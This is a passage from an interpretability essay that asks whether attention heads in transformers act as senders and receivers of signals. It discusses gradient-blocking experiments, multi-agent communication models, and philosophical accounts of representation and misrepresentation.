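Rofin and colleagues tested the pre-cached part with a task that resembles the connection from previous-token heads to induction heads. The model first receives random tokens, then has to predict tokens drawn from those that most often followed "A" among them. A two-layer model can solve this if the first layer marks every token that comes after an "A" and the second layer attends to the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next token at the position where the model writes it, because that token is random. Models with blocked feedback couldn't learn the task.

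The mark therefore looks like a true signal. The same may not be true of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, because knowing the previous word also helps predict the next one. Another possible explanation is that the blocking Rofin and colleagues describe impaired the receivers as well as the senders. They stop the gradient after the model has computed keys and values, so the weights that produce these no longer learn from attention to other positions. Wu and colleagues let those weights learn.

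This could also partly explain why blocking raised the loss about six times as much in the tiny models that Rofin and colleagues trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29, as it did in GPT-2. The texts and models also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well with and without blocking, which suggests that these signals form without feedback from later positions.

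Blocking shows what would have happened without the feedback, but a feature can have several sources at once. To measure how much each contributed, Rofin and colleagues trained a model, then trained it again with the same random seed and the same order of data. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the feature toward its final form. They did this for a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and tracks the state of the board internally. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total contribution:

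| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal next moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The model tracks squares that don't matter for the next move partly because later predictions depend on them, but probably more because of circuit sharing. So such a feature can be partly a signal and partly a by-product.

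The balance can also change during training. In the models trained on stories, one feature recorded how far into the story a token was. Later predictions began to influence this feature only after training had run for a while. Biologists think many animal signals started similarly, as cues that receivers used before selection began to shape the sender.

Repeating the training of a large model is hard, so Rofin and colleagues instead removed single features from Gemma 2 2B and divided the total change in all later predictions by the change in the next prediction. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code and other formal text. Features with high ratios also contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the ratio measures which predictions use a feature now. We can't tell from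 it why the feature formed, because a cue that many later positions have learned to use would also have a high ratio.

### A test for one sender and one receiver

These experiments block feedback between positions, for all components at once. They don't cover the connection from inhibition head 7.9 to mover head 9.9, because both heads do their work at the final "to". For a single pair, the experimenter would replace the receiver's input $x$ during training with

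$$x - \Delta_s + \mathrm{sg}(\Delta_s),$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the sender's write and $\mathrm{sg}$ is an operation that keeps a value but lets no gradient through. The sum is equal to $x$, so the receiver gets exactly the same input as before. Only the feedback along this one route disappears.

Such a test would take a lot of compute. Which head becomes the inhibition head may depend on the random starting weights, so the experimenter would have to start from the same ones. Another head might take over the role, and head 7.9 could still get feedback through other mover heads. A better test would block the routes to all the mover heads and then check whether any head writes the signal. Blocking the same number of other routes would serve as a control.

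### Conditions on the receiver

A signal with the right history may still not mean anything to its receiver. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2012) studied this problem for neurons, which neuroscientists commonly describe as senders and receivers. She requires a receiver to be competent, meaning that it can use the signals it gets to gain rewards from its environment, and to have some flexibility in how it responds to them. Cao concludes that signaling between single neurons is at best weakly meaningful. A neuron's activity may carry plenty of information in the statistical sense, but it can represent the outside world only for the whole organism.

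Attention heads seem to be in much the same position. Head 7.9 has some flexibility, because its response to 3.0 depends on the rest of its input. An MLP neuron has less, because it applies one fixed function to one number. Neither gets its own reward, since the loss depends on the model's final prediction, to which each component contributes only a little.

One could reply that gradient descent gives each component its own feedback, since it calculates how changing each weight would change the loss. If 7.9 used 3.0's output badly, training would correct 7.9 in particular. But this correction happens only during training, and its purpose is to improve the model's predictions. So someone who accepts Cao's conditions would probably say that the whole model is the receiver, and that 3.0 provides one small part of what the model uses.

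Cao's conditions concern meaning, so they don't conflict with any result of the listening test. A researcher can accept them and still say that head 3.0 affects head 7.9 by passing on information about repetition. The conditions do rule out the stronger claim that head 7.9 understands something about the text.

### One loss and no separate interests

Another objection is that components have no interests of their own. Animals that signal to each other can gain or lose separately, and so could the agents in the matrix games. But all the heads in a transformer are trained on one loss, so it may seem odd to say that one head tells another something.

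This objection would also exclude many artificial agents that researchers describe as communicating. One example is DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues developed in 2016. In DIAL, agents send each other continuous messages during training, and the gradient flows from the receiver back through the message into the sender. After training, the agents send discrete symbols instead.

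In CommNet, by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, Arthur Szlam and Rob Fergus, the agents form one large network. At each communication step, agent $j$ out of $J$ receives the average of the other agents' internal vectors:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{k \neq j} h_k.$$

An attention head that gave equal weight to all other positions and copied their vectors unchanged would compute the same thing. Backpropagation trains the whole system at once.

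These agents share a training signal, just as heads do. They meet the biologists' condition particularly well, because the receiver's gradient directly shapes what the sender learns to send. Joint training therefore doesn't rule out communication, since training the sender through the receiver's gradient is the most direct way to teach agents to communicate.

Unlike head 7.9, though, an agent in DIAL has its own observations and actions, and after training it could run on a separate computer. The head only reads from the residual stream and adds to it. An analyst can also divide a network in many ways, and the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in attention layers typically spanned several heads. So joint training doesn't prevent components from being senders and receivers, but the researcher still has to justify treating a particular head as a unit.

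The comparison also won't convince anyone who shares Lazaridou and Baroni's view that agents count as separate only if they exchange discrete symbols. By that standard, CommNet and a transformer are each a single network with an unusual structure.

### Whether a message must be able to be wrong

People can send false messages, but it's hard to say what a false message from head 3.0 would be. In the earlier example with 100 sentences, a head's output was high for 40 of the 50 repeated names and for 10 of the 50 new ones. If "high" stands for "repeat", the 20 exceptions are errors, but if it stands for "new", the other 80 cases are. The mutual information is 0.28 bits either way, so it can't determine which cases are errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that some notions of information exclude error by definition. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information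 that something is so only if it is so.

The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies this problem to interpretability. Suppose a feature is active for horses and sometimes for a cow at night. An observer who knows only the correlations can't tell whether the feature wrongly represents the cow as a horse or correctly represents "a horse or a cow at night". The speakers suggest looking at what training optimized the feature to do. If training shaped it to detect horses, its response to the cow is a mistake.

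A commenter on the dialogue rejects this standard and proposes judging a response by the predictions it leads to. On this view, the response to the cow is a mistake if it leads to wrong expectations, such as about what the animal will look like in the light. This test is easier to apply to a finished network because it depends on what later components do. Suppose head 3.0 writes its usual "repeat" output for a new name. If the mover heads then avoid that name and the model's answer gets worse, the later components have treated the name as a repeat.

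Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, made the possibility of error one of three criteria for saying that a language model represents a property:

| Criterion | What it requires | Nearest test for components |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Signaling test |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform a task | Listening test with matched swaps |
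| Misrepresentation | The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property | Cases in which the message and the text disagree |

A matched swap deliberately makes the message disagree with the text by inserting what head 3.0 writes for a new name into a text where the name is a repeat. Disagreements that the network produces itself would be better evidence. A researcher would look for sentences in which head 3.0 writes the wrong value and check whether head 7.9's response fits the message or the text.

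*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the third criterion redundant for its own purpose, which is to define when a language model has beliefs. Yetman argues against the criterion in more detail, disputing the usual reason for it, which is that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Whether a driver succeeds with a map depends on how they use it as well as on its accuracy. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they hold their compass the wrong way round, and a driver whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will do fine as long as they stay on the highways.

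These examples weaken the reason for the criterion more than the criterion itself. The map with the wrong streets does misrepresent Toronto, so it satisfies Harding's third condition. A counterexample to the criterion would have to represent a property without being able to misrepresent it. Yetman suggests knowledge, since nobody can know something false. The dispute has little practical effect for components, because an experimenter can nearly always insert a value that doesn't fit the text.

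Yetman instead proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. A driver's map carries information about the ink the printer had available, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the driver does nothing that relates to it. By-product signals fail these conditions for the same reason.

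A more practical disagreement is about scope. Harding ties representation to a particular task, while Yetman wants it to explain behavior across many tasks, just as a map helps with any route through a city. Tests on sentences about John and Mary can support a task-specific claim. A researcher would also need results from other kinds of text to say without qualification that 3.0 signals repetition to 7.9.

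Some messages may be closer to instructions than to statements, and an instruction can't be true or false. The signal from the inhibition heads could mean "the first name is the repeated one" or "don't attend to the first name". According to a theory that Artiga discusses, simple signals often have both kinds of meaning at once. A hen's food call, for example, indicates where the food is and directs her chicks to it. Artiga argues that adding this theory to the standard account of senders and receivers implies that every representation has both kinds of meaning. The experiments on head 9.9 don't show which reading is right, because they measured the response to the signal, and both readings predict the same response.
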